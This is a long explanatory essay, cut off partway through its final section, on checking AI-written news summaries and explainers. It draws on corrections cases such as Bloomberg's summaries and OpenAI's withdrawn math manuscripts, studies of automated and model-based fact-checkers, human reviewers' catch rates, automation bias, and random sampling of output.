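Bloomberg News started putting AI-written summaries on its articles in January 2025 and had corrected at least three dozen of them by the end of March. Price (2025), in *NY Times*, reproduces part of the New York Times report that revealed the number. In one case, an article said correctly that President Trump would announce car tariffs as soon as that day, but the AI summary above it gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs.

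The Washington Times (2025) used a Google search to find at least 20 removed summaries. One had wrongly said that the United Steelworkers union opposed a mill owner's plans. Bloomberg took down another for an "inaccuracy" but did not tell readers what it was.

Bloomberg said that 99% of its summaries met its editorial standards. A spokesperson added that the company is transparent about corrections and that journalists have "full control" over whether a summary appears, before and after publication. But staff told Darcy (2025), who covered the dispute in *Bloomberg and the Bots*, that they couldn't stop the tool from publishing errors. If they were right, Bloomberg was in practice releasing first, whatever its policy.

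How a 99% pass rate affects readers depends on how many summaries a publisher releases. At 20 a day, one would fail every five days, and an editor could easily handle that. At 500 a day, five would fail daily, or about 1,800 a year. If each summary had 2,000 readers, people would read a faulty one about 3.6 million times a year, minus any readings that corrections prevented.

If 1% of Bloomberg's summaries failed and it corrected every failure, then with 36 corrections it would have published about 3,600 summaries, or 40 to 50 a day since the January launch. That seems low for one of the world's largest newsrooms, especially since Darcy says the feature appeared on most stories. At 500 summaries a day, a 1% failure rate would have produced around 400 failures, and 36 corrections would cover less than a tenth of them.

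The mismatch between the 36 corrections and the 99% pass rate could have innocent explanations. The count of 36 is a minimum, and some summaries may have fallen short of the standard because they were clumsy, which doesn't call for a correction. The pass rate could also be an estimate from a sample. But if Bloomberg counted every summary as acceptable unless somebody removed it, the 99% would mostly measure how often people noticed errors. Newspapers correct only a small share of their errors, so the figure would be a poor guide to accuracy.

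Still, Bloomberg's notices let outsiders question the company's figure. The Washington Times could find removed summaries with a search engine because Bloomberg had left a note on the articles. If Bloomberg had silently edited the summaries, the public would probably never have learned of the problem.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The fastest correction of large-scale AI work came in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 unsolved problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Less than 24 hours after posting the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*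 (2026). The error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on.

OpenAI put a notice on each withdrawn paper explaining the gap in the proof. It also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to updating a citation. A spokesperson said OpenAI welcomes scrutiny from mathematicians, and that it fixes errors where it can and otherwise withdraws the paper.

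If a referee needed a week for each manuscript, reviewing all 722 would take one person nearly 14 years. Mathematicians would have waited a long time for hundreds of results because three were wrong. The public record of the withdrawals is also much better than what most news readers get when a story is corrected, because anyone who opens a withdrawn paper can see what went wrong.

It's unclear whether an outside mathematician or OpenAI found the sign error. If OpenAI did, the case mainly shows that a publisher can keep checking after release. But outside experts had reacted quickly to an earlier batch of ten results from the company, with some accusing it of research misconduct within about a week, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

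After one day, three of the 722 manuscripts had been withdrawn, or about 0.4%, but that is too early to know the final error rate. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that more errors would probably turn up. People will probably read the manuscripts that attract the most interest thoroughly and soon, but an error in an obscure one could remain for years.

Releasing first also shifts checking from the publisher to readers. A group of professional mathematicians who want to protect their subject from AI objected that nobody had asked for this work, and called the mass release a display of power. They urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. The Fields medallist Terence Tao reposted their statement, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界. If many experts took that advice, OpenAI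 would lose some of the people most able to find its mistakes.

Mathematics suits this approach unusually well. A proof contains most of what an expert needs to check it, and a sign error is an error no matter who reads it. Readers have strong reasons to look closely, because some have spent years on the same problems and others would enjoy finding a mistake by OpenAI. OpenAI also knew which papers depended on the faulty one, so it could withdraw all three together.

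People usually read a news summary because they don't already know what happened. They can't spot a wrong date or an altered quote from the text alone, and few will open the source to compare. Iris, who caught the false Poilievre quote by going through his speeches, was an exception.

General readers could still help if publishers made errors easy to report and someone answered quickly. The most useful reports would probably come from the people an explainer is about or whose work it describes. Someone at the United Steelworkers could have told Bloomberg in a minute that its summary misstated the union's position. But these people may not see the explainer for months, as happened to Williams-Hoffman with Elsevier's summary. On the day of release, a publisher could send each explainer to the people it names, with a way to reply.

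## The case for sorting by risk and letting machines check first

An editor who reviews every explainer spends most of the time on pieces with nothing seriously wrong. A publisher that corrects explainers after release depends on readers to report errors, which they often can't recognise. Supporters of a mixed approach want editors to concentrate on the explainers where an error would do the most harm, while software checks the rest before release. Editors would also read a random sample of what the software passed to see how well it works.

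### VG's two-model check

At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, software checks AI output before any person does. In the process Trattner describes, one AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of the paper's roughly 200 new articles a day, and a second model checks the suggestions. In October 2026 the second model rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist checks whatever gets through, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

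If VG's own rejection rate is similar, the filter spares its journalists about 33 suggestions a day. But we can't tell how many of those should have been rejected, since a filter that rejected every sixth suggestion at random would produce the same figure. Trattner doesn't report how many rejected suggestions were fine or how many bad ones reached a journalist, and the newsrooms would need both numbers to judge the filter.

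VG hasn't used the filter to replace human checking. It has another AI tool that helps with things like fact boxes and quizzes, and it told OpenAI that a journalist checks everything before publication. The mixed approach would go further by releasing some explainers that only software had checked. In the EU those would need a label, since the Commission doesn't count a software check as human review. Whether releasing them is wise depends largely on how accurate the software is.

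### How software checks a text

In most automated fact-checkers, a language model splits the text into separate claims, the system looks for sources on each claim, and a model judges whether the sources support it. In the sentence "The council voted on Tuesday to close two libraries," the day could be wrong while the number of libraries is right, so the checker judges them separately. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), a 2023 system called FActScore was the first to check long texts this way.

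Splitting an AI answer into separate claims rarely goes wrong. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers compared 410 extracted claims with the 15 AI answers they came from and found one that misstated the answer. Another 13 were accurate but needed the surrounding text to make sense. Still, a splitting error can hide a mistake in the text. In an example from *DecMetrics* (2025), the text gives a wrong birth date but the splitter writes down the right one, so the checker approves a claim the text never made.

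The choice of sources affects which errors a checker can find. A checker that compares a summary only with the original article can find distortions, but not mistakes in the article itself. One that searches more widely can find those too, but it has to decide which sources to trust. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a scientific claim that matches its cited source may be wrong, because the source can be outdated or disputed.

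Language models check facts badly when they have no sources. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, studied 234 corrections from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, including one for a figure of two tons that should have been 20,000. They planted similar errors in old articles and asked language models to find the wrong words from memory. GPT-5.4 scored only 52%, on a measure that falls when a model misses wrong words or flags right ones. Few people would spot some of the real errors from memory either, such as a company's capital given as 30 million yen instead of 35 million.

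### How accurate the checkers are

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested a web-searching checker on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The checker assessed each sentence 50 times and took the most common verdict, using the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. People recruited online, who weren't professional fact-checkers, were right 75.1% of the time.

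People did better than the checker where it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when people could also see the web pages and quotes the checker had found. This is probably the best evidence for the mixed approach, because people judged only about 15% of the sentences and the combination was still more accurate than the checker or people alone.

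But at 91.3% accuracy, about 167 verdicts were still wrong. Based on the study's figures, the checker had been confident about roughly 125 of these, so no person would have reviewed those sentences. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so a publisher would probably get slightly worse results on new ones.

More recent models still make many mistakes as checkers. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-6-sol on 2,675 AI-written texts, giving it the source material for each. It missed 5.9% of the texts that contradicted the source or went beyond it, but it also flagged 28.8% of the sound ones. The average of its success rates on faulty and sound texts was about 83%. A much cheaper model, Perplexity Decider, had the same average but missed 31.5% of the faulty texts and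 flagged 3.2% of the sound ones. When asked to spot contradictions of real-world facts without source material, gpt-6-sol averaged 82%.

Checkers with the same average can give a newsroom very different results. Suppose a publisher has 1,000 explainers and 200 of them are faulty. With gpt-6-sol's error rates, editors would have to review 418 flagged explainers, more than half of them sound, and 12 faulty ones would go out unseen. With Perplexity Decider's error rates, they would review only 163, but 63 faulty ones would go out unseen. Either check costs less than half a cent per text, so the main expense is the editors' time. The test texts came from older models, so the error rates could differ for today's explainers.

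Some false alarms depend on what the publisher asks the checker to find. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared AI judges with people on 900 answers to factual questions. Judges told to flag anything the reference answer didn't support tended to flag correct answers that added a true detail. Most judges agreed better with people when told to look for false claims instead. Flagging unsupported claims is sensible for a news summary, which should contain only what the article does, but it could hold up a lot of good text on a reference page that draws on many sources.

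Publishers should also test a checker in their own language. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found AI fact-checking weaker in underrepresented languages.

### Whether the checker shares the writer's blind spots

A second model is less useful if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

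Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.56.

Suppose one model checks another, each is wrong on a share *p* of items, and their errors have a correlation of *r*. When the first model is wrong, the chance that the second is wrong too is *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 8% and the errors are uncorrelated, that chance is 8%, so the second model would catch 92% of the first one's errors. With a correlation of 0.56, the chance rises to about 60%, and the second model would catch only about 40%.

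Using very different models helps less than one might hope. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models, which anyone can download, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A majority vote of five small models and six leading ones was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge made many of the same errors when grading work against a list of criteria.

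Shared blind spots should matter less when a checker compares a text with its source, but none of these results comes from that kind of check. A checker working from memory might have approved ChatGPT's "stupid trade war" quote, because several news outlets had reported Trudeau's remark in similar words, but one with the transcript could see that he said something else.

The small Norwegian newspaper Fjell-Ljom found that a model can catch some of its own errors. In *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen*, its editors, Iver Waldahl Lillegjære and Liv Maren Mæhre Vold (2026), describe asking a model to summarize the minutes of a meeting. Several times the summary included quotes, although the minutes had none. The problem shrank when they had the model check the quotes in its own answer, though they don't say by how much.

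Publishers can do some of these checks without AI. An ordinary program can search the source for the exact words of each quote, which avoids relying on a second model that might make the same mistakes as the one that wrote the text. The program would catch an invented quote but miss a real one credited to the wrong person. Lillegjære and Vold prefer fixed rules to generative AI wherever rules are enough.

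### What a random sample can show

Suppose an editor picks *n* explainers at random from those that passed the software check, and catches every error in them. If a share *p* of the explainers that passed contain an error, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This drops below 5% once *p* is higher than about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So an editor who finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/*n*, which is 1% for a sample of 300.

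Real editors miss some errors, which weakens the result. If an editor catches 60% of errors, finding none in 300 explainers only supports an error rate below about 1.7%. If three explainers in a sample of 300 are found to be faulty, the estimated error rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. If Bloomberg's 99% pass rate came from a sample like that, its summaries might have failed almost 3% of the time.

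A clean sample is weak evidence that rare, severe errors are absent. If one explainer in 10,000 contains a false accusation of a crime, a sample of 300 would include no such explainer 97% of the time, yet a publisher releasing 500 explainers a day would put out about 18 of them a year. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, editors would need to check 30,000 explainers and find no false accusations. At ten minutes each, that is 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person.

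By then the publisher would probably be using a different model, and the old sample would be weak evidence about the new one. Fjell-Ljom partly avoids this problem by running its model on its own machine, so the model changes only when the paper replaces it. Its editors also plan to build fixed sets of test tasks to rerun after each change.

### Choosing what a person reads

Since sampling can't rule out severe errors, a publisher has to decide in advance which explainers could contain them and have a person read those. At Fjell-Ljom, a person makes the final decision on any task that requires journalistic judgement or an assessment of sources, or where a mistake would have serious consequences.

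A larger publisher needs a way to rank its explainers for review. One option is to multiply the chance of an error by the harm it would do and the share of such errors a reviewer would catch, then divide by the minutes a review takes. Suppose a football summary has a 10% chance of an error, and a page about drug doses has a 1% chance. If an error about a dose would do 1,000 times as much harm, reviewing that page would prevent 100 times as much harm on average, assuming both reviews take equally long and catch the same share of errors. The estimate should include harm to the people the explainer is about, as well as its readers. Explainers whose errors could do harm that a correction can't undo should rank near the top.

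Reviewers can also sort the claims within a long explainer. Huang and colleagues note that an AI research report may contain hundreds of claims and that checking one can take hours, so they had specialists check only 40 per report, chosen by importance and risk. An editor with half an hour for a page about vaccines could start with the doses and age limits and leave the history of the vaccine to software.

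Critics object that it is hard to judge risk before checking the text, and they are partly right. Few publishers would have flagged Elsevier's questions and answers about a paper on radioactive particles as risky, but they gave the wrong number of measurements, which made Williams-Hoffman's work look much weaker than it was. The topic alone is therefore a poor guide. Sorting by what the draft contains would be better, since software can easily flag direct quotes, medical instructions and accusations against named people. A rule that every quote must be checked against the original would have covered the false Poilievre quote, which appeared in an otherwise routine-looking political story.

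A checker's confidence can help sort explainers, but in the Google DeepMind study, the checker had been confident in three-quarters of the wrong verdicts that remained. Editors should therefore draw part of their random sample from explainers the software rated as safe. This will show whether ordinary errors are common there, though it will miss most of the rare ones.

A more serious objection is that people stop checking carefully when they know software has already looked, a form of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Jain and colleagues found some evidence of this. When people saw the checker's verdict along with its reasoning or its confidence, they did worse on the sentences it had got wrong than they would have done alone. Showing only the search results and quotes didn't have this effect, and helped on the sentences the checker had got right.

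Once people had more practice, the search results and quotes no longer helped them, and seeing the checker's full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate overall. An experienced editor might do best to check a risky explainer before looking at the software's verdict.

Huang and colleagues report more encouraging results. PhD-level specialists working alone correctly judged only 60.8% of a set of test claims from their own fields. After four rounds in which they weighed the evidence to settle disagreements between the existing verdicts and an AI system's, accuracy rose to 90.9%. The AI systems also improved from round to round, so the specialists accounted for only part of the gain. When Jain and colleagues showed people two opposing AI arguments, the arguments neither misled nor helped them.

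Test claims like those Huang and colleagues used could help keep reviewers alert. The researchers hid them among the real claims, where they made up a quarter of all items, and told the specialists that full pay depended on passing hidden tests. Most of the test claims contained planted errors. A newsroom couldn't spend a quarter of its reviewing time on test claims, but it could plant a few errors a week and count how many its editors find. It would need a reliable way to remove any they miss before release.

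## How many errors human reviewers catch

The value of pre-release review depends heavily on the share of errors that reviewers catch. A few hours' delay may be worthwhile if editors remove nine errors in ten. If they remove only three, most errors still reach the audience, and the publisher has paid for review but also needs a good corrections process.

A newsroom can't work out from its own records what share of errors its editors catch, because those records leave out the errors that both editors and readers miss. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a known number of errors in a text.

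### Planted errors in journal manuscripts

Medical journals have tested reviewers for decades by planting errors in papers. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and two colleagues at the BMJ, a British medical journal, put eight deliberate errors into a paper about to be published and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two errors. Nobody spotted more than five, and 16% spotted none. The researchers hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports, but neither change affected how many errors they found.

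A larger trial followed, with 607 BMJ reviewers. It sent each reviewer three papers during the trial, each with nine major and five minor errors of method, according to *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008). Between 418 and 522 reviewers reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishing. On average they found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. Haste doesn't explain the missed errors, because a review took nearly two hours on average, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*.

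These counts may be too low, because a reviewer who wants to reject a paper has no reason to list everything wrong with it. One of Godlee's reviewers wrote to Times Higher Education that they had named three fatal flaws, stopped there, and offered to look more closely if the journal wanted. But the larger trial suggests that this explains only part of the result. The most commonly found error, a biased way of assigning patients to treatments, was noticed by over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection and under 40% of those who didn't. The second group is the one that matters for the catch rate, because those reviewers would have let the paper through.

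Reviewers also miss flaws that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of randomised trials in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the real gaps in reporting. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* reports that 68% of reviewers in an experiment with a fictitious manuscript didn't realise that the results did not support the conclusions.

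Journals usually ask two or three people to review a paper. If each reviewer independently finds 29% of the errors, two would together find 1 − 0.71², or about 50%, and three would find about 64%. The real gain from adding reviewers is probably smaller, since they tend to notice the same obvious errors.

An editor can check an AI explainer against its source, which makes the job easier in one respect, but people often don't check. In a survey in *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invalid citations, 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. The sample is small, but it suggests that having a source available doesn't ensure that reviewers will check it.

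### People checking AI text

The experiment closest to an editor approving AI drafts comes from medicine. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written reply to edit and send. Four of the replies contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty replies, and only one of the 20 dealt with all four.

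The physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty draft replies without editing them, according to Epocrates, a medical reference service. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

People do better when checking is their only task. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) asked 162 Americans recruited online to judge AI answers about three science news articles. Each person saw 15 answers, of which about 30% were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI-written explanation of the answer.

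The researchers report the share of verdicts that were right (*A*) and the share of answers that people accepted (*P*). With 30% of answers wrong, these figures give a catch rate of 0.5 + (*A* − *P*)/0.6. That is about 74% for people with the full article, 81% for people with the three paragraphs and 41% for people with the AI explanation. All three groups were about equally confident in their verdicts.

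Some of the wrong answers contained large errors. One placed a Scottish study in Canada, and another replaced motion-activated cameras with drones. A changed figure or a slightly altered quote would be harder to notice, so 74% probably overstates how often reviewers would catch the kind of error that AI explainers contain in 2026.

Reviewers catch the highest share of errors when the errors show up in the text itself. A misheard word often makes nonsense of its sentence, and a reader can see the mistake when a report mentions the left knee in one line and the right knee in the next. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which researchers put omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right into 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior ones caught 80%. In medical notes made by speech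 recognition, human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, a fall of about 88%, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare.

An invented quote usually does neither. An editor who reads an AI explainer without opening its sources seems more likely to catch about a third of the errors, as the physicians did, than 80–90%, as the radiologists did.

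### Errors that read well

Steven Rosenbaum's book on AI and truth, *The Future of Truth*, came out in May 2026 with 26 faulty quotes. Rosenbaum (2026) says in *I wrote The Future of Truth* that the book had gone through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and that editors and proofreaders had challenged citations. A New York Times reporter began asking about the quotes within days of publication.

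Rosenbaum used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language. The early errors, such as dead links and quotes with no source, were easy to spot, and people removed them. The errors they missed read smoothly, including a remark attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher that she never made.

Rosenbaum also says that the AI "fixed" some quotes during the editing. If so, a quote could have been correct when an editor checked it and false by the next round. Rosenbaum is defending a reputation, so this may not be the full story, but it does give a practical reason to check quotes last, after any AI tool has finished with the text.

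We can't calculate a catch rate from this case, because nobody knows how many false quotes the editors removed. The same is true of the Poilievre quote in the New York Times, which also read well. An opposition leader might call members who had left his party "turncoats", so nothing about the line would prompt an editor to check it.

Editors can also miss errors that simple arithmetic would catch. Starting in November 2022, the technology site CNET published 77 financial explainers drafted by an AI tool, and said that its editors had checked them. One claimed that a $10,000 deposit at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in a year. The correct figure is $300. After outsiders pointed out mistakes in January 2023, CNET rechecked all 77 explainers and corrected 41. Many of the corrections were small, and the AI of 2022 was far worse than today's. But the editors could have found those errors before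 release, and they found them only during the recheck.

Reviewers seem to miss more errors when the prose is good. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) concludes that fluent language and citations can hide factual errors from the people evaluating a text. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. An editor may therefore read a text less carefully because it has citations, though citations help only if somebody opens them.

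People's reports that they check AI output are weak evidence that they catch its errors. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the 1,503 Americans surveyed say they check AI output, for example by comparing it with other online resources. The physicians who sent faulty replies had also been asked to check them.

### Automation bias

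Reviewers of AI text are also open to automation bias, because the machine has already proposed an answer. Researchers first described this bias in aviation. Reviewers may follow the machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it, or miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest measurement, a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists each rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

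Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those mammograms wrong, despite reading mammograms every day. The experiment is only a loose match for editing, because rating a mammogram is a judgement call with no source to look up. An editor who checks sources should be harder to mislead.

Some researchers think experiments exaggerate the problem because the participants have no reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four all used experts on tasks that fit their work, while many of the nine paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The criticism is fair for much of the literature and may apply to Irons and colleagues, who also used members of the public.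 It applies less to the physicians, who were doing a version of their own job.

Automation bias probably also explains the 41% catch rate with AI explanations. Irons and colleagues told the AI to justify each answer, so it often argued for wrong ones, and people accepted them. They trusted the explanations no more than other people trusted the article, but they trusted the AI that wrote the answers more. Editors might catch fewer errors if a newsroom gives them an AI-written note on why a draft is accurate than if it gives them only the source.

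The effect of time pressure is less clear. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me*, and one said of rushed work, "I just need to get it done, even if it is lower quality." But in the experiment with science articles, people with three paragraphs took 33 seconds per answer, compared with 46 for people with the full article, and caught at least as many errors. They saved time mostly by searching less.

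### Why rare errors slip through

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect* and have found it in airport baggage screening and radiology. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells when only 10% of all the cells were cancerous, and a smaller share when half were. The researchers had told them the proportion in advance, so surprise can't explain the difference.

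Part of the explanation is that an editor who wants to make the fewest wrong calls should demand stronger evidence of an error when errors are rare. If a share *π* of the sentences in a draft are false, the editor should flag a sentence only if what they notice about it is at least (1 − *π*)/*π* times as likely in a false sentence as in a true one. When half the sentences are false, that threshold is 1, so a slight doubt is enough. When 2.5% are false, as in the browser summaries, the threshold is 39, so the editor will not flag a sentence because of a slight doubt.

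That would be sensible if a miss and a needless check did equal harm, but they don't. If a false sentence in print does 39 times as much harm as an unnecessary check of the source, the threshold drops back to 1. An editor-in-chief can help lower it by telling staff that nobody will mind a query that finds no error.

A long run of good output also makes people stop checking. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed one person who checked the AI's work carefully at first, but stopped after deciding it was doing a good job. Another interviewee became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

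The researchers then had 36 people supervise an AI that wrote code. Sometimes the code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it had a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. People often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. They fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of the 11 that came after a single correct task. The numbers are small, but the pattern fits the interviews.

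This evidence suggests that experiments overstate the share of errors reviewers catch in practice. In the tests with patients' messages and science articles, between a fifth and a third of the items were faulty. An editor at Bergens Tidende, where false statements "almost never" appear, might go weeks without seeing one. No experiment seems to have measured how far the catch rate for text falls when errors are this rare, and the effect found with pictures of cells may not carry over exactly. Still, editors are unlikely to catch a larger share of errors when they hardly expect any.

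### Reviewers who know the material

People who favour review can reasonably answer much of this evidence. The BMJ's reviewers hadn't run the trials they read about, and Biro's physicians were answering messages in a simulation rather than messages from patients they knew. A reporter at Bergens Tidende who checks a summary of her own story knows the material much better.

*Who Thinks First?* (2026) comes close to testing how many errors human reviewers catch. In the experiment, 398 people, nearly all of them graduates, wrote an essay about the four-day working week from summaries of four sources. Immediately afterwards, they judged eight AI-written passages of 150 words each, based on the same summaries. Half of the passages either misrepresented the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support. People could look at the summaries while they judged, and took two to three minutes per passage.

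They identified 779 of the 1,592 flawed passages, or 49%. They did better than the physicians, but they had just worked with the material, had it in front of them, and were checking a text in which half the passages were wrong. People who had to draft an argument before the AI would write for them checked all eight passages in 17 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for people who could use a chatbot freely, but they didn't catch significantly more flaws. Knowing the material may therefore improve a reviewer's speed more than their accuracy.

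Still, reading four summaries for an essay isn't the same as reporting a story. Reviewers did better in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a study in which six physicians wrote discharge notes from AI drafts. An audit of 50 drafts found one invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. This result is encouraging, but it is based on a single error.

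The error was also easy for a professional to question, because a splint is a physical object that somebody either applied or didn't. A reporter will likewise remember who resigned and what the meeting was about, but is less likely to remember whether unemployment rose by 2.3% or 3.2%, or which of two councillors used a phrase. The merged sentence that the Sacramento Bee's reporters overlooked was an error of this second kind, in which each part was true of somebody.

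The reply is therefore partly right. A reporter who quickly checks a summary of her own story will probably catch the errors that would most embarrass the paper, but miss many of the wrong details.

### What raises the catch rate

The most promising change is to show reviewers the evidence next to the claim. In the experiment with science articles, people who saw three relevant paragraphs caught slightly more wrong answers than people who had to search the whole article, though the difference could be due to chance. They also rejected about 16% of the correct answers, compared with 9% for those who searched the whole article, probably because the paragraphs sometimes left out information they needed. The full text seemed to work better for answers that drew on several parts of an article. A newsroom could give editors the relevant paragraphs for checking names, dates and quotes, and have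 them read the whole source to check a summary's main point.

Reviewers also have to check every claim. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this, though with AI reviewers rather than people. They caught none of the planted defects without looking at the source, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to cover every line. They were good at guessing where to look, since a random lookup would have found only 15%. A human editor who spot-checks three claims out of nine shouldn't expect to do much better than 48%.

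Checking line by line doesn't reveal what a draft leaves out. *For the record* notes that omissions may be especially hard to find because a reviewer has to notice that something is missing. AI systems also have trouble finding omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that every AI system missed were all deletions. One remedy is for the editor to read the source and write down its main points before opening the draft.

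Training reviewers has had disappointing results. The BMJ's trained reviewers found more major errors than the others at first, but the benefit had gone six months later, according to ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes changes to peer review. A meta-analysis of four trials with 616 reviewers found that training had no effect on review quality, although results varied a lot between trials. Checklists look only slightly better. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* says that an extra review based on reporting guidelines might improve papers a little, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

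Reviewers may catch more errors if they regularly practise on material that contains many. In a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling app, Epping and colleagues showed people pictures of cells, 20% of which were cancerous, and mixed in practice pictures for which people learned the right answer. When 20% of the practice pictures were cancerous, people missed more than a third of the cancerous cells in the other pictures. When half of the practice pictures were cancerous, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms. So a newsroom that plants errors to keep its editors alert should probably make them much more common in practice drafts than in real ones.

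A second reader can find many problems that the first one missed. At the Immune Epitope Database, a catalogue of research on what the immune system recognises, a second curator checks each record that the first makes from a scientific paper. *A behind‐the‐scenes tour of the IEDB curation process* reports that the second curator found problems in 72 of a sample of 97 records. The 192 problems included 102 mistakes and 74 cases of missing data, and only 10 were typos. Some of the problems were breaches of the database's own rules, which a newspaper wouldn't count as errors.

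Additional readers catch more errors if the publisher checks every sentence that any of them flags than if it follows the majority. Suppose each reader catches 49% of errors, as the students did with rare cancerous cells, and they miss errors independently. If the publisher checks every flagged sentence, two readers catch about 74% of errors and three catch about 87%. If three readers vote and the majority decides, they catch only about 48%, slightly fewer than one reader alone. Epping and colleagues likewise found that majority votes among the students missed more of the rare cells than individual students did.

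Adding a second reader also produces more false alarms. If each reader wrongly flags 5% of the sound sentences, two readers will flag nearly 10% between them, and someone has to check each one. In a ten-sentence summary, that means about one unnecessary check, which is little work for catching 50% more errors.

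## Newspaper corrections: how many are made, who sees them and what they do to trust

Newspapers correct only a small share of their errors. The best evidence comes from Scott Maier, who teaches journalism at the University of Oregon. He asked people who appeared in news stories whether the stories were accurate, then counted how many of the inaccurate ones the papers had corrected.

### Maier's count

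Slate described the study in 2007, when Maier presented it. Starting on an arbitrary date, researchers clipped stories by local reporters from ten metropolitan dailies, including the Miami Herald and the Philadelphia Inquirer, until they had 3,600. They took stories from the front page and the metro, business and lifestyle sections, and left out sport, opinion and reviews. They then sent a survey to one main source in each story who had firsthand knowledge of the events.

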